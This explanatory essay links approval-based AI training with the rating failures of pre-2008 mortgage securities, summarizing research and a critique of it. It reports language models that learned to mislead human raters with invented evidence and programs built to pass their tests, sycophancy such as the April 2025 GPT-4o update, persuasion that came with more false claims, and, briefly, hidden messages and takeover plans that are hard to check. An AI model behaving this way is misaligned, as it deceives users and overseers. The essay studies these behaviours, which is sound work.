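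One reader replied that this doesn't show the most impressive world to be worse than other worlds that pass. If how good a world looks is people's best estimate of how good it is, the best-looking world could still be the best bet, even though a better one exists. Another reader suggested that it might be worse, because as a world gets closer to perfect, real improvements become harder to find while exploiting a human bias stays about as easy. Near perfection, the easiest way to make a world look better may be to give up something of real value.

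Both sides can be right about different attributes. The simplest way for a program to show the correct list for any file the shop owner might upload is to read the file correctly, so the owner can trust what is on the screen. The owner can't judge security from the list, because a safe program and an unsafe one show the same list. It is also much easier for a generator to add "this program is secure" to its summary than to fix a security hole.

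## Experiments on models trained to win human approval

If nobody can check a model's answers, it can win approval by sounding right even when it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for approval makes it mislead real people in this way, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

The experiments used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that puzzle, 34 on average.

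Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and had already learned to imitate human work. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI systems. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the reward was whether the program passed its two easiest tests. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

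People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
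|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The correctness of the answers barely changed. With the first reward model, raters accepted wrong answers 24.1 percentage points more often and ended up less accurate than chance. They tried at least as hard as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

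When defending a wrong answer, the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed the raters' own tests. One of them passed all of the raters' tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The original model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but it was so clearly organised that the raters easily found its mistake.

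### A judge that had not read the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task were not given the story. They scored each argument from the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so their scores could reflect whether an answer sounded right but not whether it was.

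The model being trained also received only 482 tokens of input, about a tenth of an average passage, because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the questions, and it rated 86–88% of them insufficient. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

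They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version, giving both the model and the reward model the full story. They had to use Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out how much of the gain came from the newer model, they ran it with the old restrictions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the decline in the original experiment was not robust to a change of model.

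Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would still accept more wrong answers from the corrected model. They also did not retrain with the other reward model, which produced the 24.1-point rise, or redo the programming training. They found that the code truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read.

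According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is true of many raters, but the paper had presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention the restriction. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to how much an AI company's training misleads people, though they are better evidence of what happens when raters lack the facts. The theory of partially informed raters also predicts problems in that case.

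In the reading task, training did not select for correctness when the judge lacked the story. Correctness improved when the judge had it, but the generator also got the story back at the same time, so the improvement may not be due to the judge's access alone.

In the programming task, Wen and colleagues also trained a model with all of a puzzle's tests as the reward, instead of the two easiest. Correctness rose, and acceptance of wrong programs increased much less than it had with the two easiest tests. They also rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, so training ignored the quality of its arguments. That model became more accurate too, but its arguments were generally unconvincing and left raters unsure.

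### Simulated customers, voters and readers

Companies may also train AI on sales, votes or clicks. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between two messages for each item. The characters saw the messages but not the source texts, so they couldn't tell whether a smartwatch case described as silicone was really silicone.

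One training method taught the model to write more like the winning messages. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then compared new messages with their sources and flagged problems. The table gives the percentage of messages flagged, with a slash between the two methods' results.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
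| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 / 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 / 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 / 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 / 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 / 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 / 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 / 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 / 5.53 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 / 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 / 1.37 |

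The relative changes sound much larger than the absolute ones. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, but that means it went from about 9 misleading pitches to about 15 among the 1,024 products in the evaluation. The same training raised Qwen's share of wins against the original model by only 0.08 points, so in this case the extra misrepresentation brought almost no gain in sales. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which is harder to dismiss.

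In Llama's social media posts, by contrast, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while the posts became more popular with the audience. Winning approval therefore doesn't always require giving up accuracy, even when the audience can't check it.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19% and 18% in relative terms. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The direction of a hidden change therefore depended on the model, the task and how the audience was described.

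Like the simulated customers, real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The comparisons confirm the gain in appeal, but they don't test whether real customers would have noticed the false claims.

The flags are uncertain. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 sales pitches, including all ten that the humans considered honest. But a checker that wrongly flags 1% of honest pitches would still get all ten right about 90% of the time, and that error rate is about as high as the rates in question.

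### Training for persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models and reported their opinions before and after.

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the generator wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one it scored as most persuasive, a form of best-of-k selection.

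With open-source Llama models, using a reward model to choose among replies increased the average change of opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Nothing in the procedure rewarded falsehood, so this looks like a mild case of selection *of* inaccuracy without selection *for* it. With commercial models, the same method increased the change of opinion by only 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies varied less and left the reward model less to choose from.

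Other changes caused larger drops in accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that false claims are not more persuasive. When they told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all their conditions, the number of checkable claims best predicted persuasion, and counting the inaccurate ones separately did not improve the prediction. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model that makes more and more claims may run out of facts it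 can state reliably.

The most persuasive combination of methods produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, and about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7, so a listener might learn both more true things and more false things from the persuasive AI.

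When the researchers trained Llama models to imitate highly persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasion didn't measurably change, so copying successful persuasion didn't always reduce accuracy.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examined whether listeners could tell which claims were false, using newer models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had "lied or made things up". Listeners felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and the two kinds were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

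In those conversations, accuracy was nearly an unperceived attribute, though the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and listeners with more time could have looked things up. Accuracy also varied widely between generators, as expected if unseen attributes come from the generator. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

### Agreeing with the user

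A user who believes something false may like an answer that repeats it. Researchers call an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter people sycophancy, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when selection makes it worse. Let g be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it corrects it. Let U be the share of the generator's replies to that request that score no higher than this one. Best of k then changes the rate of agreement by

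k · Cov(g, U^(k−1))

Suppose half of a generator's replies agree with the mistake, and U averages 0.6 for those replies and 0.4 for the corrections. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05. Picking the better-scoring of two replies therefore raises agreement by 10 points, from 50% to 60%. Unlike the earlier best-of-k formula, this one doesn't assume bell curves.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models. For each question on which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, they wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they applied best of k, sycophancy rose with k on those questions and fell on the others.

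Raters could favour replies that agree with a user's mistake because they share it, or because they notice it and still prefer the kinder reply. Their ratings would look the same either way. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because that person is especially likely to share the mistake.

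OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o released in April 2025. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT's users give to answers to their own questions. The new model flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process did not include a test for it. The company went ahead because users had responded well, finished the release on 25 April, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

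OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. This is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, and several things changed at once, so it can't show how much user feedback contributed. It does show that people had noticed something before the launch, but that OpenAI gave their impression less weight than the numbers. Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy.

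Later models still have the problem. Cheng (2025) measured how often 11 leading models explicitly approved of what a user had done. The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), reports that the models did so 49% more often than people when responding to requests for personal advice.

In the same research, participants discussed real conflicts in their lives with an AI system. Talking to a sycophantic one made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but more eager to use the AI again. Training on those users' approval would reward these harmful replies without counting the views of the other person in the conflict.

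Anthropic published figures for its model Claude in 2026, which Willison (2026) quotes. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. These rates may be higher partly because the right answers on both subjects are hard to look up, but the figures don't show whether approval training caused the behaviour.

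### Attributes nobody measured

Researchers had something the judges lacked, such as an answer key, a full set of tests or the original product description, so they could show that training had changed an attribute the judges couldn't see. For an attribute that nobody can measure, researchers have to extrapolate.

The extrapolation could be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and nobody knows which bias is larger. It could be too pessimistic because researchers tend to look where they expect damage. El and Zou's five checks all tested for problems, so they would have missed any hidden improvement. The extrapolation could be too optimistic because developers can work on a problem once they have a test for it, as OpenAI set out to do with sycophancy, so the problems that last longest may be the ones without a test.

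Wen and colleagues hadn't planned to study readability, but they noticed from their raters' explanations that the trained model's programs were hard to follow. They then measured the programs and found that the wrong ones were less often divided into small, named parts and had more complicated logic. Readability had played no part in the reward. These measurements don't by themselves explain the change. If Chandna and colleagues are right about the length limit, some of it came from that technical setting and not from optimizing for approval.

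A fairer test would start with a long list of measurable attributes, chosen whether or not anyone expects harm. The researchers would show the judges a random half of the attributes, train the generator on the judges' approval, and measure how the other half changed. El and Zou's mixed results suggest that the hidden attributes wouldn't all get worse. This test would give a much better idea of what usually happens to attributes that judges can't see, but only those that somebody had thought to measure.

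## Mortgage securities designed to meet credit-rating criteria before 2008

Experiments on approval training can show what people missed, but only on a small scale. Mortgage securities are a much larger case from finance. Before 2008, American banks designed them to earn high credit ratings, and investors bought them largely because of those ratings. Defaults later exposed what the rating agencies had missed. Few cases of products designed to pass a check are as well documented, because two official inquiries obtained emails and testimony from the people involved.

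A security is a tradable claim to future payments. A credit rating grades how likely the holder is to receive those payments, from AAA (the highest) to D (in default). Anything below BBB− counts as junk. The main rating agencies are the private companies Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. In this market, the banks correspond to the generator, the investors to the selector, and an agency's model roughly to a reward model. *Triple-A Failure* (Lowenstein, 2008) describes the business as turning risky mortgages into suitable investments for people who knew nothing about the loans.

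### Pooling and tranching

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains how banks made safe securities out of risky ones. The banks pooled many loans or bonds in one fund, then divided the fund's income into claims called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. The senior tranche loses nothing until the junior tranche is worthless.

In the simplest example, a fund holds two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The fund sells a senior claim, which pays $1 unless both bonds default, and a junior claim, which pays $1 only if neither does. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and the junior claim fails 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. If the bonds always default together, both claims fail 10% of the time, so the senior claim is no safer than a single bond.

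If the correlation between the two defaults is ρ, the senior claim fails with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ and the junior claim with probability 0.19 − 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between defaults | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two figures add up to 20% in every row, because tranching moves risk from one buyer to another without removing any. An investor who studied each bond separately would learn nothing about which row applies.

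With three claims on three independent bonds that each have a 10% chance of failing, the claims fail 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1% of the time, so two thirds of the money is in claims safer than the bonds. Banks could also repeat the process. If a new fund combines two junior claims, each from a separate pair of bonds and each with a 19% chance of failing, its senior claim fails only 3.6% of the time, provided all four bonds are independent.

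*The CDO Machine* (2011), a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report on the crisis, explains that investors were reluctant to buy the lower tranches of mortgage-backed securities, often rated BBB. Banks therefore pooled these tranches into new securities, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and sold most of the result as AAA. One banker said that they had "created the investor". The CDOs' own lower tranches often went into other CDOs. A CDO made from tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

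### What a rating measured and what it left out

A rating was an estimate of either the chance of default or the expected loss. According to figures from Fitch that Coval and colleagues reproduce, a corporate bond rated AAA had a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years, and one rated BBB− had a 7.26% chance. An agency could rate a company's bond by studying that company alone, but to rate a tranche it also had to know how likely the underlying debts were to default together.

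Small errors in these estimates have large effects. If each bond's chance of default is 20% instead of the estimated 10%, the senior claim on two independent bonds fails four times as often as expected, and one on three fails eight times as often.

Coval and colleagues simulated a more realistic case, with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and would return half its value if it did. The correlation between defaults was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. In each pool, a junior tranche took the first 6% of losses and a middle tranche took the next 6%. The senior tranche, which made up the other 88%, earned a AAA rating. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a CDO-squared with the same three layers, and 94% of it also earned a AAA rating.

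The table shows what happened to two of the AAA tranches when the assumptions proved wrong. It leaves out the plus and minus grades.

| What was actually true | Senior tranche of an original pool | Middle tranche of the CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions correct | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% of bonds default | AAA | BBB |
| 10% of bonds default | A | Below the rating scale |
| Correlation is 0.4 | A | B |
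| Correlation is 0.6 | BBB | C |

An investor would have seen the same AAA rating on the original senior tranche and the CDO-squared tranche. With defaults at 10%, the senior tranche lost only 0.01% of its expected payoff, while the CDO-squared tranche lost half.

Ratings also left out when losses would occur. A bond that fails only if a hurricane hits a certain coast could have the same rating as one that fails only in a deep recession, if each has a 1% chance of failing. But someone who owned a hundred hurricane bonds, each for a different coast, would lose about 1% of the money. Someone who owned a hundred recession bonds would usually lose nothing and occasionally lose everything, at a time when people were also losing jobs and other investments.

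Coval and colleagues argue that senior tranches resembled the recession bond. A large pool averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers, leaving mostly the risk of trouble across the whole economy. Many AAA tranches paid slightly more interest than AAA corporate bonds, which made them look like a bargain, but the difference was too small to compensate for this risk. An investor who picked the AAA security with the highest interest would therefore tend to pick, unintentionally, one that failed at the worst time, during a recession.

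### Working backward from the rating

*Rating Agency Data Aided Wall Street in Mortgage Deals* (Morgenson and Story, 2010) reports that banks had the rating agencies' formulas and had hired some of the people who devised them. According to former agency employees, banks started from the rating they wanted and worked backward. Former Goldman Sachs workers called this "ratings arbitrage". Naked Capitalism's *Were the Ratings Agencies Duped Rather Than Dumb* (2010) quotes a newspaper saying the aim was to find the worst bonds that a deal could include and still get a given rating, because cheaper bonds meant more profit. According to The Daily Beast, one trick was to add a little commercial property to a pool so that the formula would score the pool as more diverse.

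As with a flawed reward model, a bank that tried more pools was more likely to find one whose risk the model underestimated. Some of the models' errors were large. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) reports that S&P's CDO model set correlated defaults at 30 out of 100 for corporate bonds and 40 for mortgage-backed securities. The former head of S&P's CDO group later said that the figure for mortgages should have been 80 or 90. If these figures are treated as correlations in the two-bond example, the senior claim would fail 4.6% of the time at 40, 8.2% at 80 and 9.1% at 90.

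The agencies also had little data on the new kinds of mortgage, and almost none from years when house prices fell. A former Moody's manager compared this to forecasting the weather in Hawaii from a century of records in Antarctica. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006.

When a deal didn't meet a rating agency's criteria, a bank could try to change how the agency evaluated it. A Citigroup banker wrote to S&P in 2006 about a new model, saying he would be "happy to comply, if we pass" and would otherwise ask for an exception. A UBS banker warned S&P that if it used a stricter method, UBS might take its deals only to Moody's and Fitch. Richard Michalek, an analyst at Moody's, testified that several banks had asked the agency to take him off their deals because he examined the deals too closely.

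Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of an agency's own model. The AAA tranches were larger on average than the model implied, and the CDOs whose AAA tranches had been enlarged most later suffered worse downgrades. Human judgement made the ratings less accurate than the model's direct results, although in principle it could have corrected a model that banks were exploiting.

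The CDO Vertical ABS 2007-1 shows how this could happen without anyone simply inventing a rating. In spring 2007, S&P's analysts complained that UBS was not giving them the information they needed. A senior director replied that such deals were "likely not to perform". The analysts kept working and found that one tranche missed its target rating by a hundredth of a percentage point. A day later, one of them discovered a mistake that had made the calculation too strict, and the deal passed.

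That may well have been a real mistake. But people who look for mistakes only when a deal fails will tend to correct the errors that count against it and leave the ones that favour it. S&P rated three of Vertical's nine tranches AAA and all but one investment grade. Six months later, Moody's downgraded all but one to junk, and in 2008 the CDO was liquidated.

### The downgrades

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them rated AAA. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31% of all tranches in CDOs made from mortgages and other consumer debts, according to figures that Coval and colleagues cite. Of 30 AAA tranches in such CDOs that Merrill Lynch arranged that year, 27 fell to junk. An index of 20 mortgage-backed securities rated BBB, the usual ingredients of these CDOs, fell from as high as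 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

A downgrade is an opinion about future losses, so these figures don't show how much money investors lost. The Senate subcommittee also blames the downgrades of July 2007 for helping to set off the collapse. S&P disputes this, telling Huffington Post (2011) that the downgrades reflected poor credit quality and did not cause it.

In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, the head of Moody's told the Senate that the agency had become stricter between 2003 and 2006. He said that a AAA tranche of a typical 2006 security would not lose money unless more than half the underlying mortgages defaulted and only half the value of those homes was recovered, which is a cushion of about 25%. His defence is consistent with the simulation, where the original senior tranches also held up well, but it doesn't cover CDOs made from lower tranches, which were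 the most fragile in the simulation.

### Borrowers who looked the same on paper

By designing securities to meet rating criteria, the banks also changed the loans. A lender has reason to find out whether a borrower's job is secure if it will keep the mortgage. It has less reason if it plans to sell the mortgage to investors who will see only the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and a few other facts.

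Rajan, Seru and Vig, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), studied subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) from 1997 to 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, the interest rates they charged depended more on the facts reported to investors and less on other information the lenders might have had. Among borrowers whose reported facts were similar, those who got loans became riskier.

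The researchers then fitted a statistical model of defaults to the early years, when lenders sold fewer loans, and applied it to the later ones. The model predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most. It had been reasonable for the loans it was fitted to, but lenders changed how they chose borrowers, so a credit score of 640 no longer indicated the same risk of default. A reward model can fail in the same way if it is trained on one generator's answers and then used to help train another generator.

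Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, compared loans to borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620. By a rule of thumb in the market, lenders could sell loans more easily if the borrower scored at least 620. Someone who scores 621 is hardly different from someone who scores 619, so loans just above the line should default about as often as those just below it, or slightly less. But among loans made with little proof of income, those just above the line defaulted around 10–25% more often. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked these borrowers less carefully because the loans were easier to sell.

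Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, explain the jump differently. The government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised lenders to look harder at applicants who scored below 620. Lenders who followed that advice for all their loans would scrutinize borrowers just above 620 less, and those borrowers would default more often, even if the lenders never sold a mortgage. In some groups of loans, Bubb and Kaufman found jumps in lending and defaults at 620 without a matching jump in the share of loans that lenders sold, which is hard to reconcile with Keys and colleagues' explanation.

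The jump at 620 is therefore weak evidence that selling loans made lenders careless. Rajan and colleagues' results don't depend on the cutoff, so they are better evidence. Under both explanations of the jump, though, lenders who relied on the credit score accepted borrowers who were riskier in ways the score didn't show.

### Tampering that is hard to detect

Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge (2010) show in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that demanding all the paperwork might not have been enough to protect investors. In their model, a seller builds many CDOs from a large collection of assets. Some of the assets are "lemons", worth less than they appear, and only the seller knows which.

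An honest seller spreads the assets at random, so each CDO gets a few lemons and can absorb the losses. A dishonest seller puts extra lemons in a small group of CDOs, enough to make them likely to fail. The seller then arranges the rest so that each CDO still contains the usual number of assets and each asset still appears in the usual number of CDOs.

Buyers can see which assets are in each CDO, but to detect the tampering they would have to find a group of CDOs that share unusually many assets. This is a version of the planted dense subgraph problem, in which someone hides an unusually well-connected cluster inside a large random network. Nobody has found a fast way to detect the cluster when it is small enough and only slightly better connected than the rest of the network, and Arora and his co-authors assume that none exists. Under that assumption, a buyer with complete information about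 the deals and ordinary computing power cannot tell the honest seller from the dishonest one.

The result shows that this is possible but is not evidence that any bank did it. Banks had little need to, because adding a few commercial properties could already improve a rating. The result also depends on the seller choosing which assets go into which security. If a public lottery assigned the assets, the seller could not concentrate the lemons, and buyers would not need to search for them.

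### Competing explanations of the bad ratings

The Senate subcommittee puts much of the blame on the practice of having issuers, not investors, pay for ratings. It compares this to a seller hiring the buyer's appraiser. The emails support this explanation. S&P staff discussed changing their criteria because they risked losing deals, and managers at Moody's had to explain even small falls in market share.

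Companies pay for the ratings of their ordinary bonds, just as banks pay for the ratings of CDOs, but this conflict of interest does more harm with CDOs because they are easier to redesign. A bank can replace a few bonds in a pool and run the rating model again, while a company can't easily rebuild its business to fit a model. A committee at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, overlooked this difference in 2005 when it concluded that the conflict was no worse for CDOs and that the agencies' concern for their reputations would restrain them.

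Banks could also shop for ratings by asking several agencies and hiring the most generous. Executives of Moody's and S&P confirmed to the Senate that this happened. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if the other agencies had been less generous. They call this evidence suggestive. However, most CDOs had at least two ratings, and the agencies usually agreed, so shopping for a single generous opinion can't explain most of the failures. Competition for business may have made all the agencies more generous, in which case investors would have learned less from a second rating than they thought.

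A more innocent explanation is that nearly everyone expected house prices to keep rising. In March 2007, an investment firm asked Fitch what would happen to its model if prices fell by 1–2% a year for an extended period. Fitch replied that the model would break down completely, and that the damage might extend to securities rated AA or AAA. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, all of which arranged CDOs, were among those that lost the most because they had believed their own models and kept the supposedly safest tranches. If the banks had known these securities were worthless, they probably wouldn't have kept so many, although regulation also encouraged them to hold AAA securities by letting them set aside less capital.

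Some of the rating errors were present before prices fell, so shared optimism can't fully explain them. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2009) studied ratings of mortgage-backed securities issued from 2001 to 2007. The ratings were informative, in that better-rated deals performed better. But securities backed by visibly riskier mortgages did worse than their ratings implied throughout the period, and for a given level of risk the ratings became more generous between 2005 and 2007. A simple statistical model could identify the riskier mortgages, so the agencies could have accounted for this risk without predicting a crash.

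The belief about house prices best explains why so many securities failed at once. It doesn't explain why the agencies left known faults in their models or adjusted the results upwards. The payments and the competition for business explain that more convincingly. Under any of these explanations, banks could have designed deals around the models' errors, whether or not anyone at the banks recognised them as errors.

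Not all investors were deceived about something they cared about. According to the Senate subcommittee, legal rules required many banks, insurers and pension funds to hold securities with high ratings. A fund manager who needed a AAA label and a good rate of interest might have bought the same CDO even after learning how fragile it was. That manager would have known about the fragility but not cared about it, so more disclosure would have done little for the people whose pensions were at stake.

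### How far the comparison with AI proposals goes

Designing securities to meet rating criteria most closely resembles approval training. In both cases, a producer repeatedly adjusts its product to do well on a fixed measure that omits things the buyer or user needs. The theorem about incomplete objectives predicts that those things will get worse if they compete with what is measured, as mortgage quality did. This can happen without bad intent. A banker who kept changing a pool until the model rated it AAA could exploit the model's error about correlation without knowing the error existed.

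The two-bond example also applies to software. Suppose a shop uses a second program to catch attacks that get past the first, and each program misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If one AI system wrote both programs and made the same mistake twice, the figure could be as high as 10%. Buying the programs from different AI companies may help less than the owner expects, since the coding agents that Wu and colleagues tested often failed on the same tasks. The owner could not see this risk by inspecting each program separately, just as nobody could see the correlation between two bonds by studying each one alone.

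The comparison is weaker for a shop owner who picks one of three programs. The owner doesn't give the AI system a formula in advance, and the system can't threaten to take its business to a more lenient owner. The owner also has to live with the result, whereas a rating agency collected its fee when the deal closed. A company that sells safety evaluations to AI developers and depends on them for its income would be a closer match for the agencies.

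CDOs also affected the market their safety depended on, whereas a program for listing customers has no such effect on its own test results. Demand for mortgages to put in CDOs encouraged lenders to make more loans, which helped push up house prices. Rising prices kept defaults low and made the models look accurate.

People study these securities because they failed. Companies that issue ordinary bonds have also long known roughly what the rating agencies look for and have tried to provide it, without a comparable collapse. The mortgage case illustrates how designing a product to pass a check can go badly wrong, but we can't estimate from it how often that happens.

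## Whether checking a proposal is easier than producing it

Moody's and S&P only had to judge mortgage securities, not build them, and they still got many of them badly wrong. The hope that people can supervise AI systems more skilled than themselves depends on judging usually being easier than building.

The generator–verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a good proposal and checking that it is good. Checking can be much easier than producing for one attribute of a proposal and harder for another. The table gives rough, hypothetical times for an experienced programmer working on the online shop's program.

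| Attribute | Time to produce it | Time to check it in somebody else's program |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the right list for one file of 200 customers | A day | Ten minutes |
| Loads a million records in 5 seconds | Two days | One timed run |
| Is safe whatever file an attacker uploads | An extra hour, with a restricted file reader | A week, without certainty at the end |
| Suits the shop's plans for the next five years | Depends on the plans | Depends on the plans |

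In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap between producing and checking an answer in language models. A factual gap is like the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. A computational gap appears in puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to confirm. An aesthetic gap appears when people recognise great prose that they could never write, though nobody can measure objectively whether they are right.

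### One bad case or every case

A witness is evidence that makes a claim about a proposal easy to check. Suppose a program has 30 on/off settings, and somebody says it crashes under one combination of them. They can name the combination, and the owner can try it. That combination is a witness, and it is only 30 symbols long.

Somebody who says that the program never crashes has no single combination to point to. There are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, and trying them all at a thousand per second takes 12 days. With 60 settings it takes about 37 million years, while the witness for a crash has grown only from 30 symbols to 60. If F(x) means that the program fails on input x, the two claims are

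there is an x such that F(x)

for every x, not F(x)

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short witness that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" has one. If each test run is short, "Does any combination crash this program?" is in NP, and "Is this program free of crashes?" is in co-NP.

A larger class, PSPACE, contains the questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes many questions about strategy, such as whether the first player in a game of limited length can always win. This is true if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on until the first player wins. A written winning strategy must include an answer to every sequence of replies. With ten possible replies in each of ten rounds, there are ten billion sequences.

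A commenter on John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* applied complexity classes to plans written by AI. Confirming that a plan contains no hidden message is more like a co-NP question. Deciding whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world may be more like a PSPACE question.

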